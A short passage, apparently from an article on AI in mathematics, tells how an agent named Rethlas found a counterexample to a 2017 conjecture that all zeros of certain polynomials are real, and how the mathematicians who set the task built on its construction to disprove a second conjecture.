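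People can also take a result further than the system that produced it. The polynomial problem in Liu's table came from a 2017 conjecture that all the zeros of certain polynomials are real. Rethlas found a counterexample and stopped, as its instructions required. The mathematicians who had set the task turned Rethlas's construction into a general method, gave it a geometric meaning, and used it to disprove a second conjecture they had not given the agent.
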